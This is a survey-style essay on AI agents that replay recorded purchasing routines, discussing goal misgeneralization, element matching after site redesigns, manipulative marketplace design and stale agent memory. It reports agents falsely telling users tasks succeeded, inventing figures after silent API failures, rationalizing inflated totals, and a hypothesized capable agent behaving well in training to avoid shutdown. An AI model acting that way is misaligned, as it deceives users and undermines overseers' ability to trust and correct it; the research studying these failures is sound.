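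Before placing any orders, an agent could apply this idea by making up results pages and looking for one where its remaining rules would lead to very different purchases, such as a page with Norden at $58 and a store brand at $22. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on every distinguishing level, and nobody has assigned rewards to the made-up pages, so the manager would have to say which box she wanted.

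### Predicting which goal an agent learns

These results show when an agent could learn the wrong goal, but not which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict the goal from the agent's training. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained many of them on a second object, using more than 100 training sequences in all. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

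The agents had not been trained to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than color. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had favored color over shape, so the result may depend on the particular shapes, colors and networks. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second.

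To predict these preferences, Brown and Young give each color and shape a value and simulate how training changes it. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on the object raises those values until the sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, all feature values change at the same rate and start at 0, and the target is 4.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
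| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, a red ring is already worth 2 after the first stage, so red and ring each need to rise by only 1 to bring the total to 4. "Ring" ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The agent values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, so it prefers its old goal to its latest one.

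The full method also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. It made better predictions than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. All the agents were small networks in mazes, and the researchers trained each one only once. Language models also go through several stages of training, so their histories might affect whether they read a recording as "Norden" or "cheapest", but this experiment didn't test language models.

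### Learned goals and stored routines

The manager's routine fails for the same basic reason as the coin agent, which is that everything the learner saw fits two goals. An unwanted $58 order would probably count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, since they include the flight assistant, which also learned from a user's choices. The agent also needs contrasting examples, because identical paper orders help it as little as more demonstrations in the usual layout helped the robots.

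The coin agent's percentages don't apply to demonstrated routines. A coin agent trains on a huge number of levels, and each level changes the agent only slightly. By contrast, a single contrasting order can eliminate a rule from a version space, and a single sentence from the manager can eliminate one from a skill. But two or three recordings are very unlikely to include a situation that comes up in 2% of months.

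The biggest difference between a routine and a trained agent is that people can read the routine. Brown and Young's agents each have 4.8 million parameters, and no parameter is labeled "prefers crosses". Chen and colleagues tried to redirect π0.5 by replacing its internal state with one computed for another task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none when they left the original state in place, but it never completed the other task. The manager can delete her skill or edit it. If she replaces "Norden" with "the cheapest", the next run should buy the store brand.

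Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. An agent trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true, which earns the same feedback as honesty as long as the evaluators are right. Someone who reads a skill has more to go on than behavior, but the model that follows the skill is also a trained agent, and the manager can't read the model.

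Shah and colleagues worry mainly about a far more capable agent with the wrong goal, which might behave well during training because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. A skill file can't hide its contents or resist deletion, so this worry applies to the model and not the routine.

Shah and colleagues also imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant knows that she would rather have a video call, but its learned goal is to book restaurants, so it tries to persuade her to go. They warn that a learned goal may depend on anything that stayed fixed during training, and that there are always many such things. In the paper routine, one condition that stayed fixed is that the office prints documents.

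The manager's agent could make a similar mistake without having learned a wrong goal. It might have read the email announcing that the office has stopped printing, and it might answer correctly if asked whether the office needed paper. But its job is to follow the skill, which includes ordering paper every month. An instruction to check first whether anyone still needs paper might be enough to prevent the mistake, whereas Alice's assistant would probably need retraining.

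None of these experiments tests that case directly. The agent that followed its partner ignored clear evidence of failure, but it was not a language model and had no written instructions. Gopher, a language model that did have them, is several generations old. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

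## When the page layout changes

After the supplier redesigns its website, the agent has to find the same paper in a new place. Its binding method largely determines whether it buys the right paper, stops with an error or buys something else.

### Finding the paper again

The most literal routine stores a position on the screen. A click at x = 420, y = 310 still works after the site changes its colors, but it can't follow anything that moves. It also rarely produces an error, because there is nearly always something at that position. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AppAgent-Claw*, make positions a little more portable by storing them as fractions of the monitor's width and height:

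relative x = (x − left edge of monitor) / width of monitor.

If an agent stores a click's position as a fraction of the screen, a click halfway across one monitor lands halfway across a larger one. This helps if the page stretches in proportion, but many pages rearrange their content instead. When an advertisement takes the first slot, a click recorded there opens the advertised product, whether the position was stored as a fraction or in pixels.

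A *page selector*, the kind of locator that web-testing tools record, keeps working when its element moves or changes color, as long as the attribute it names, such as an ID or a piece of text, stays the same. An ID should belong to only one element, but websites have little reason to keep it stable because visitors never see it. *Ringer* (Barman, Chasins and colleagues, 2016) reports 1,499 changes to IDs in 60 seconds on one Amazon page that didn't reload. If the ID a selector names is gone, the selector finds nothing and the run stops. A selector for the first item in the list of results finds something as long as the list isn't empty, so it picks the advertised product now at the top without an error.

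Sikuli, a 2009 system by Yeh, Chang and Miller, searches the screen for a saved picture of the target. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) lists Sikuli among the forerunners of its own system, which also works with pictures. With a picture of the Norden box, an agent could find the paper in any slot, but it would probably fail if the supplier replaced the photo or the screen switched to dark mode. A picture of a button is less useful, because a page of search results may have ten identical "Add to cart" buttons, and software that doesn't check for duplicates may click the wrong one.

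Ringer records hundreds of attributes for each element the user clicks, and during replay it selects the element that matches the most of them. Barman and her coauthors argue that people search similarly, looking in roughly the same place for something that looks roughly the same. In a test on 30 web pages, the method still identified 83% of elements after 37 days, 22 percentage points more than the next best approach. Ringer also replayed 25 of 34 complete tasks, compared with 6 for CoScripter, which Tessa Lau had worked on.

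A count of matching attributes can still favor the wrong product. Suppose the software stored ten attributes of the Norden link:

- three that identify the product: its text, its photo and its web address
- four that describe its place: its rank in the list, its height on the page, its path through the page's code and the element above it
- three that every search result shares, such as the font

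When an advertisement takes the first slot, the advertised product matches seven of these attributes and Norden matches six, so the software picks the advertisement. If four attributes described the product and three described its position, Norden would win. The version-space vote had the same weakness, because its outcome depended on how many position rules the designer had included.

GPA, a research prototype from Salesforce, uses an element's neighbors to find it. Zhao, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *GPA*, give the example of a checkbox next to the word "Edit" on a page full of identical checkboxes. The system stores the distance from the checkbox to each nearby element. If a neighbor was r_x across and r_y down from the target in the recording, and the target is now at (x, y) on a page stretched by s_x and s_y, the neighbor should be at

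(x + s_x r_x, y + s_y r_y).

The software tries many combinations of position and stretch. It scores each one by how close the matching elements are to their predicted places, and closer neighbors count for more. A missing neighbor lowers the score but doesn't rule out a position. In the manager's case, the Norden name and photo would move to the second slot together, so GPA should find the right result. It would have more trouble with a redesign that put the name and the button in different parts of the page.

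The most abstract routines store a description for a model to interpret. Tan, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree*, save "Click the 'search' button" instead of "Click #btn-123", because another website may well have a search button but is unlikely to use that ID. *UI-Mate* likewise gives its agent no coordinates from the demonstration, so the agent must work from the current screen. *AutoRPA* (2026) describes a hybrid in which generated code looks for elements by their text and type, and a model chooses only when several match.

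A description can still work after a complete redesign, but the result depends on what the model chose to describe. If it wrote "the first result", the agent will find a first result on almost any page and buy the advertised product. With "the Norden A4 paper", the agent should find Norden in the second slot. But if Norden A4 is sold out, a model strongly inclined to finish the task might buy Norden's recycled paper instead, whereas an exact selector would stop.

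| What line 4 stores | Changes it usually survives | Choice with an advertisement in the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | new colors | advertised product |
| Selector for the first item in the list | the list moves | advertised product |
| Selector for the text "Norden A4" | the product moves | Norden |
| Picture of the Norden box | the product moves | Norden |
| Many attributes | a few attributes change | depends on the attributes |
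| Target and its neighbors | the whole search result moves | probably Norden |
| Description: "the first result" | most redesigns | advertised product |
| Description: "the Norden A4 paper" | most redesigns | Norden |

More abstract methods keep working through more redesigns. Here, though, a simple selector for "Norden A4" does better than a language model looking for "the first result", because the selector identifies the product, which may no longer be the first result.

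### When to click and when to stop

Even a click on the right element can go wrong if it comes too early. In an example from Barman and colleagues, a user looking at a black camera on Amazon clicks the silver version. The page turns gray while the new price loads, but it still accepts clicks. Anyone who clicks "Add to cart" at that moment gets the black camera. A person would probably notice the gray page and wait, but a simple replay tool would not.

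Ringer replays the recording several times to determine which server responses it must wait for before each action. To identify successful runs, it uses a postcondition, which is text the user selects that should appear at the end, such as the camera's full name, including the word "Silver". If the manager selected "Norden A4" on the confirmation page, a run that bought the advertised product would fail this check, but it would pass if she selected "Thank you for your order". Even the stricter check would catch the mistake only after the order had gone through. Repeated replays suit tasks that only read information, such as looking up a price, but each complete replay of a purchase could order another box of paper.

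*Syll* describes a more flexible system, in which the recording indicates what to expect at each step. During replay, the system signals whether to advance, wait or repair, and it switches to recovery when it can't find the target.

Any method that scores possible matches also needs a rule for weak ones. GPA multiplies a measure of how well a position explains the elements on the screen by a measure of how closely its best guesses agree about that position, so a low value for either keeps the score low. When the score is too low, the software waits a second, checks the screen again, and reports a failure if it runs out of attempts. Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* describes this as pausing rather than guessing. Workflows that repair themselves after a redesign are still on the company's research roadmap.

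In a pilot with 16 desktop tasks, GPA succeeded every time and took 34 seconds on average. A Gemini 3 Pro agent working from a written version of the same demonstrations succeeded 89% of the time and took 329 seconds. The agent did worse on longer tasks, where it had more chances to misread a label or click the wrong thing. The pilot was small and wasn't meant to test redesigned pages, so it mainly shows that a fixed procedure can be fast and reliable while the interface stays much the same.

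Zhao, Liew and colleagues acknowledge that GPA can't reason or make decisions. In a calendar, it can select only the recorded date, because for any other date it would have to work out which month is showing and how many clicks it needs. The researchers also want to track preconditions, which would require a reliable estimate of the software's state. If a calendar opens on a different month, the grid of days looks much the same, so clicking the recorded day could easily select the wrong date without producing an error.

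AppAgent-Claw allows more guessing. It first looks near the recorded position for a 96-by-96-pixel picture of the target. If that fails, it searches the whole monitor for a larger picture that includes the target and its surroundings. If that fails too, it can click the recorded position, adjusted for the size of the monitor.

In their main test, Song and colleagues replayed five recorded workflows ten times each, and all 50 runs succeeded. They then tested three of the workflows under four conditions, with nine runs per condition. In dark mode, the small pictures matched none of the targets, and the software used recorded positions for 94.9% of clicks. All nine runs still succeeded, presumably because dark mode changes colors but not positions.

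The same fallback could do harm on the supplier's website. Suppose Norden changes its packaging the same month the advertisement appears. Neither picture matches, so the software clicks the old position and opens the page for the advertised product. AppAgent-Claw can check after a click that the next step's target has appeared, but that target is the "Add to cart" button. Every product page has one, so the check passes and the software adds the wrong paper to the cart.

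Song and colleagues designed their system for repeated use on the same machine, with the application in the foreground and a similar arrangement of monitors and windows. They don't claim that it can handle layout changes, and they caution against reading the results as evidence that it would work after an arbitrary redesign. Within those limits, guessing a position seems reasonable for creating a note or playing a song, where a mistake does little harm. When the routine spends money, stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than guessing wrong.

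### EchoPath: aiming an old click at a new screen

EchoPath replays stored actions directly and calls a language model when a step doesn't fit. Its routines come from agents' own successful runs instead of users' demonstrations. Each routine has nine parts:

- phrases that describe the task, for finding the routine later
- the name of the application
- preconditions and expected effects
- the list of actions
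- pictures of the targets and other evidence about the screen
- the inputs that may change, such as search text
- evidence that the original run produced the right result
- a report on whether the routine is fit for reuse
- a status, such as active or quarantined

When a new request arrives, the software scores each candidate routine. The score is 0.40 times the similarity in wording, plus a fixed amount for each of six yes-or-no tests the routine passes, such as whether it is active and whether it belongs to the right application. The score must reach 0.75. A routine has to pass all six tests anyway, which gives it 0.60, so in practice the rule requires a similarity of at least 0.375. A standing request to order the monthly paper will match equally well every month, whatever the paper costs.

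To re-aim a click, EchoPath slides the stored picture C over the current screenshot and compares it with each patch Q of the same size:

score = Σ(Q − Q̄)(C − C̄) / (‖Q − Q̄‖ ‖C − C̄‖).

Q̄ and C̄ are the average brightness of the patch and the picture, and the double bars are the overall size of the differences from those averages. The score is 1 if the pattern of light and dark is identical, and negative scores count as 0. Nearly blank pictures need a different formula. The software repeats the search with the picture at sizes from half to double the original. It accepts the best match only if its score is at least 0.78 and at least 0.02 higher than the score of the next best place on the screen. If the screen had ten identical buttons, the best two scores would be almost equal, so EchoPath would reject the step before clicking.

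A threshold of 0.78 allows small differences, possibly including a different price. If the stored picture showed the whole search result for Norden, changing "$24" to "$58" would alter only a few characters, so the match would probably still pass.

Re-aiming can fail when the step still makes sense but the software can't find its target, perhaps because a pop-up covers the button. EchoPath then gives a model the stored picture and the current screen. The model is allowed to locate the target or close whatever is in the way, but not to start on the rest of the task. Re-aiming can also fail because the routine no longer fits. The wrong application may be open, a required document may be missing, or the last action may have had an unexpected result. In that case, EchoPath stops direct replay and returns control to an agent that plans from the current screen, sometimes with the old routine as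 a reference.

Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues tested the system on 159 tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Agents first completed the tasks at a screen resolution of 1920 × 1080 and then repeated them at 1600 × 900, so that copying the old coordinates would not work. For comparison, the researchers tested Synapse, which shows a model its earlier runs and has it plan each task again.

| System and model | Tasks completed | Median tokens | Median time |
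|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPath, GPT-5.5 | 91.2% | 20,370 | 128 seconds |
| EchoPath, Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 30,503 | 139 seconds |
| EchoPath, Kimi K3 | 87.3% | 19,928 | 131 seconds |
| Synapse, GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 586,386 | 316 seconds |

With GPT-5.5, EchoPath completed about as many tasks as Synapse while using over 90% fewer tokens and about 60% less time. But the experiment is a mild test of changing layouts, because only the resolution differed between the two runs. EchoPath stores a routine only after a successful run, so an agent had previously completed each of the 14 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed.

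A separate test of re-aiming has a similar limit, because each picture the software looked for came from the same screenshot it then searched. After the researchers randomly resized the screenshots, the software accepted a match in 190 of 200 cases, and every accepted match was within 10 pixels of the right point. The researchers warn that rearranged toolbars, translated interfaces and near-identical elements could still cause problems, and they recommend the system for workplaces that control their software versions.

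Before replay begins, EchoPath checks whether the current screen is a suitable starting point. The researchers tested this check on 50 routines, using stored screenshots. It accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens, and 46 of 50 where some preliminary steps were already done. It rejected only 39 of 50 unsuitable screens, even though these came from a different application whenever possible. The researchers attribute the wrong rejections to repetitive or unclear targets and suggest that one picture may not be enough to identify a common control. That might also explain the 11 wrong acceptances, since many programs have similar buttons and menus. Later checks could still stop some of these runs, but the test ended before any clicks.

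EchoPath was much better at protecting the fixed parts of a routine. In 50 tests it accepted every permitted change to an input, such as a new search term, and in 50 others it rejected every attempt to change a fixed action. If the manager asked for two boxes, the software could change the quantity if the routine listed it as an input. It would have to reject the routine if she asked for a different product and the product wasn't an input.

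### SKILL.nb: code, instructions and retirement

A stored program is fast and predictable, while written instructions let the agent adapt. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) presents a system that keeps both and chooses between them at each step. It stores each workflow as a notebook, a file that can hold text, code and the results of running the code. Each step has a short statement of its purpose, written instructions, and checks before and after it, and some steps also have code.

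The system runs the first check and tries a local repair if the page has changed. It then runs the code. If the result doesn't pass the second check, the agent follows the instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the statement of purpose alone. One published example opens a form on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. Its second check requires the right web address and the words "Source branch" and "Target branch" on the page.

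Over time, the system collects evidence about which workflows to keep and how to store their steps.

| Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Release a workflow for reuse | number of similar past runs |
| Write code for a step | number of successful runs that support it |
| Demote a step from code to instructions | number of accepted repairs to the step |
| Retire a workflow | cost of repairs across all its steps |

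For retirement, the system adds up the tokens it has spent on repairing each step and divides the total by the cost of the most expensive single repair in its calibration logs. It caps the result at 1 and averages over the steps:

repair burden = (1/n) Σ min(1, repair cost of step i / highest cost of one repair).

In a six-step paper order with one troublesome button, the burden could not exceed 1/6, so the button alone would be unlikely to cause the whole workflow to be retired. Crossing a threshold triggers a review by other agents, and the workflow changes only if the new version passes their tests.

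The thresholds also come from past runs. The system estimates how often each threshold would have let through a harmful change, and the upper limit of that estimate must not exceed 5%. The formula El Hattami and his coauthors use requires at least 52 cases to meet this standard, even with a perfect record. A company that runs many similar workflows could collect that many quickly, but collecting them from one monthly order would take more than four years.

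To test the system on real layout changes, the researchers used 180 tasks on GitLab. The systems built their workflows or memories on version 15.7, then used them without further updates on versions 16.11 and 18.9. The researchers moved the site's data to the new versions with GitLab's official upgrade procedure, so the tasks stayed the same while the pages changed. For example, to open a project's history in version 15.7, an agent had to click a link labeled "48 Commits". The later versions have a "History" button instead, in two different places.

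The two comparison systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, store lessons from past tasks as text for a model to read. The next table shows how many of the 180 tasks each system completed on version 18.9 when it started with nothing and when it started with what it had learned on version 15.7.

| System | Started with nothing | Reused old material | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 | −14.4 points |
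| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 | −11.1 points |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 | +0.6 points |

On version 16.11, SKILL.nb lost 1.7 points and the better of the other two lost 10.6. El Hattami and colleagues found that the old memories contained click identifiers and instructions that depended on the arrangement of the old pages, so using an outdated memory was worse than using none.

SKILL.nb avoided that harm, but it succeeded about as often with its old workflows as without them. This is what one would expect, since the agent can abandon old code, and then old instructions, when they stop working, and can always solve the step afresh. That ability is still valuable for a routine that someone wants to keep through a redesign.

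Other tests suggest that the checks matter. On 258 harder web tasks, the full system succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 32.6% without checks. Removing the checks also raised the share of previously working tasks that the system's updates broke from 3.3% to 18.6%. The system also did worse with only code (31.0%) or only instructions (33.3%). In another test, the researchers reworded the requests and started the agent from different pages. Of the tasks that SKILL.nb had solved once, 91.7% succeeded in all three repeat runs, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank.

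El Hattami and colleagues warn that the checks can be wrong. A bad step counts as a success if the check is too lenient, and the system repairs or demotes a working step if the check is too strict. Either mistake also distorts the evidence for later decisions.

The rules for demotion and retirement have a more basic gap, because they respond only to steps that need repair. If the office stops printing but the supplier's website stays the same, every monthly order will still go through. No step will need repair, so the burden will stay at zero, and each successful run will add to the evidence for turning more of the routine into code.

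### What a passed check establishes

Good checks for the manager's order might be conditions such as "Search results visible", which Tan and colleagues use to work out which stage of a task an agent has reached. Robot planners also check conditions before acting.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search | the search box is visible | results for "A4 paper" are visible |
| Choose the paper | Norden A4 is in the results | the product page is for Norden A4 |
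| Add to cart | the button works | the cart holds one box of Norden A4 |
| Place the order | the cart holds nothing else | the confirmation lists Norden A4 |

These checks would catch the advertisement, a wrong product added because the page was slow, and a box left in the cart from an earlier run. If the manager wanted Norden at any price and the office still needed paper, the agent would need little else.

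All eight checks pass when the price is $58, and they also pass after the office has stopped printing. They establish that the agent can carry out each step on this page and that the step has had its usual effect. They don't establish whether the manager would want the order, and better image matching or a more careful model wouldn't change that. An agent could check that the price is still $24, but then it would also stop at $25.

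Like Hammoudi's tests of web applications, the EchoPath and GitLab experiments kept the goal fixed, so they could not have revealed this gap. Keeping the goal fixed is sensible when studying layout, since otherwise a failure could have several causes. But a run then counts as a success if it produces the result that was right the first time, even if the agent has ordered one more box of Norden for an office without a printer.

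## When prices and meanings change but the page looks the same

With Norden at $58, the manager's order passes every check on its steps. If her skill had also kept the $24 price from the recording, the agent could compare it with the new price, but it would still have to guess what the $24 had meant to her.

### What the $24 meant

She might have been unwilling to pay any more than she did. She might have wanted the lowest price on the page, whatever it was, or had a ceiling of about $40, well above what she paid. All three explanations fit the recording, but they lead to different orders once prices change.

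| Prices | Buy Norden at up to $24 | Buy the cheapest A4 | Buy Norden at up to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norden $25, store brand $27 | nothing | Norden, $25 | Norden, $25 |
| Norden $24, store brand $22 | Norden, $24 | store brand, $22 | Norden, $24 |
| Norden $58, store brand $55 | nothing | store brand, $55 | nothing |

An agent that follows the rule "buy the cheapest" will always place the order, even when a shortage has doubled every price on the page. The $40 price ceiling is probably the most sensible of these rules.

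An agent that doesn't know her ceiling could allow a margin instead. But if it accepts any increase of up to 20% over last month's price, Norden's price can rise from $24 to $58 in five orders without the agent pausing. If it always compares with the original $24, it will stop permanently once ordinary inflation raises the price above $28.80.

Some buyers have signed contracts that let prices change. Mitchell (2026), in *Amazon's Growing Role in Public Purchasing Shows the Dangers of Algorithmic Pricing*, quotes an agreement between Amazon and a public agency: "This contract will not need to be amended when prices fluctuate." On one day in January 2023, Pittsburgh's schools paid $57.99 a case for tissues and Denver's paid $36.91. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR) estimates that local governments would have saved at least 17% on routine supplies if they had always received Amazon's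 lowest price. It also compared 628 office and classroom products and found an independent dealer cheaper on 68% of them, so which item counts as "the cheapest" depends on the shop the manager used when she recorded the task.

### The price on the page and the price at checkout

If a skill specifies "the cheapest" product instead of a particular one, such as "Norden", the agent has to compare products again every month on a page the seller designed.

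*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose products when a marketplace uses common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement and costs that appear late. The researchers built nine imitation marketplaces, each with a plain version and a version that used these tactics, and kept the products and prices the same in both. They wrote requests that exactly one product satisfied best. Agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time in the plain version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales tactics. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents bought it in none of 60 runs before the move and in 48 of 60 afterwards.

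Costs that appear late can also mislead an agent. In one test, the search results listed the true price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra, set to low reasoning effort, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always one with a delayed price. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 100% when no tactics were in use. Terra also improved when the researchers had it identify the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before buying, with its success on one set of tasks rising from 11.7% to 66.7%.

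The law offers only partial protection. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to display total prices since May 2025, but that total may exclude government charges and shipping until just before payment. The rule doesn't cover office paper. Human buyers tend to stick with a choice they made on a low base price, but an agent with a fixed budget can follow an instruction to stop when it can't establish the total.

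Without such an instruction, an agent may explain the difference away. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, quotes the reasoning of an agent buying a stand for a gaming headset. The cart also contained an item called "Packaging", and the total was $928.20. The agent noted that this was more than it had anticipated, attributed the price to quality materials and continued to checkout.

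If the manager states a ceiling, a payment system can enforce it. *ActWithin* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user approve constraints in advance for purchases an agent will make without her, and *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) mentions a spending cap among those constraints. But a ceiling covers only part of what the manager wants. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), an agent using a similar Mastercard system keeps to the approved merchants and a $60 limit but buys the wrong variant of the product. A $60 limit would also allow Norden at $58.

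### Prices that move during a purchase

A price can also change after the agent has read it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the agent was working out its next action. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 when the agent clicks. All ten failed this test and similar ones involving a share price, an auction bid and an item that sold out. Three of the ten coped well when a pop-up or advertisement moved the target, because they located elements through the page's code instead of by screen position. That didn't help with the ticket, because the price had changed but the correct button to click had not.

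Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's standing instructions made no measurable difference. Software that monitored the page while the model was planning and checked for changes immediately before the click prevented every failure in 14 test cases run ten times each. If it found a change, it canceled the action and alerted the user. It also reduced the time a change could go unnoticed from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. However, it can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones, so a refreshed advertisement may also stop a purchase.

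In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) update the planned action instead of canceling it. On three tasks with moving targets or changing text, replacing the old position or text with the latest one just before acting raised one model's success rate from 0% to 99–100%. This works for a login code that expires every few seconds, because the user always wants the current code, but not for the ticket, where the new price is a reason not to buy. For such cases, their system can discard the planned action and have the model decide again.

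Both methods compare the page with its state a few seconds earlier. Norden already costs $58 when the manager's agent opens the supplier's site and still costs $58 at checkout, so neither method would react.

Tests that change prices between runs seem to be rare. The closest may be *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a fictional user's phone with 3,051 past events and 130 incomplete requests, such as booking his "usual" restaurant. In some tasks, his habits had recently shifted or his usual choice was unavailable. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% for carrying out the necessary operations but met all of this user's requirements in only 47.7% of tasks. Only 23 tasks involved such changes, so the scores mostly reflect how agents handled ordinary gaps in the requests.

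### When 1 no longer means one box

The page shows the price, but it may not show what an entry means. Suppose the supplier starts selling paper in cartons of five boxes and mentions this only on a help page. The quantity field still accepts a 1, but the office now gets five boxes.

Software services already disagree about what the same number means. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experience Rot* that in Todoist, a task manager, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others. Day 0 of the week is Monday in Python and Sunday in JavaScript. If a service switched from one convention to the other, old requests would still be valid but would do something different.

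An error message would turn a silent change into a breakage. To find out when services give one, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent faulty requests to live commercial services from 27 companies. They used *APIs*, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. Some rules about valid requests were machine-readable, such as a list of allowed values. All 111 requests that broke one of these produced an error. Other rules appeared only in sentences written for human readers, and 44 of the 61 requests that broke one of those failed silently. (Both counts leave out requests that the service managed to interpret correctly.)

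In one silent failure, a people-search service expected company sizes in the form "51,200". Given "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. An agent would have no obvious reason to doubt that result. Li, Guo and colleagues also sent five services a field that didn't exist, and four ignored it and returned normal results.

Only 15.2% of parameters across 2,501 public API descriptions had a machine-readable rule. When the researchers gave twelve language models ordinary tasks on some of these services, the models rarely recovered from silent failures. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another search term 11 times and never found the right one. In 41% of those runs, the model told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

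The 44 out of 61 isn't an estimate for the web as a whole, because the researchers tested inexpensive, read-only services available through one intermediary. They are affiliated with that company, and its own software generated 110 of the 111 errors. None of the requests was a purchase. A web form may also be safer than an API, because a drop-down menu offers only valid choices. But a menu wouldn't help with the cartons, since 1 is valid both before and after the change.

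### Experience that goes out of date

Xu and colleagues studied what agents do after such a change. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Their main results come from these changes.

| What changes | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Field name | attendees | guests |
| Structure | end time | duration in minutes |
| Allowed values | "urgent" to "low" | "p0" to "p3" |
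| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest |
| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January |
| Duration | minutes | seconds |

Both versions of the service acknowledged outdated requests the same way as correct ones. In one run, an agent using version A scheduled a meeting and entered the participants under "attendees". The service then changed to version B, and the agent received an updated list of fields that included "guests". The agent wrote "attendees" again. The service saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting successfully.

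In the experiment, some agents had first completed a similar task on the current version, so their experience was valid. Others had completed it on the other version, so their experience was outdated. A third group had no experience. The researchers counted only earlier tasks that had succeeded, and they ran every change in both directions. All agents could search the current documentation, which was complete in some tests but in others gave only a value's range, such as priority being a number from 1 to 4. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly, averaged over six models.

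| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: gives only the range of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete: fields and values appear only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: fields and values also appear in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

In the first row, valid experience supplied what the documentation left out, which is why developers give agents a memory. Agents without experience had to guess, and they were right every time when January was month 1 and 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning on their first attempt.

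When the documentation was complete, one search would have found the correct answer, but at most 6% of experienced agents searched it before making a change, whether or not their experience was still valid. GLM-5.3-Flash detected that a field was missing from the current list but wrote in its reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, 347 ended with the agent reporting success. The share was 92% when the documentation was incomplete.

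When the mail client switched its default between replying to the sender and replying to everyone, agents with outdated experience still succeeded every time because they always stated whom the reply should go to. Stating the quantity would similarly protect the manager's order if the supplier raised its default from one box to two. Her recording has no entry for quantity, so a skill with the instruction "order one box" is safer than an exact copy of her steps.

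### Why experience makes agents stop checking

Xu and colleagues haven't established why agents stop checking, but the results fit a pattern that *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps when the stored run was right, but an agent can also copy a mistake, store the result and copy it again.

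Xiong and colleagues measured the effect in an agent that answers questions about medical records. With a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, the agent was right 16.9% of the time. When it also stored every new run, accuracy fell to 13.0%. Storing only the runs that matched known correct answers raised accuracy to 38.9%, and it rose to 42.7% when the agent also deleted stored examples that had led to poor results. When a language model judged the runs instead, deleting examples helped this agent slightly but made agents for driving and network security worse.

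That last result matters for the paper order, which has no answer key. A judge that hasn't been given the manager's ceiling would count each $58 order as a success and a good example for next month.

Deleting a bad example may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent can follow a faulty rule and then derive the same rule again from the resulting run. They propose storing only runs and their outcomes, and writing new guidance for each task. This gave higher overall success than the other memory designs they tested, at the lowest average cost in model calls. Keeping the original runs might also help the manager a little, because the recording still contains the $24 that a skill may have left out.

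In Xu and colleagues' tests, the form of the memory affected the size of the problem. Each final task required information from the earlier task, so agents without experience almost always failed.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Note written by the agent | 99% | 72% |
| Most relevant parts of that note | 96% | 76% |
| Skill: a script plus a note | 91% | 61% |

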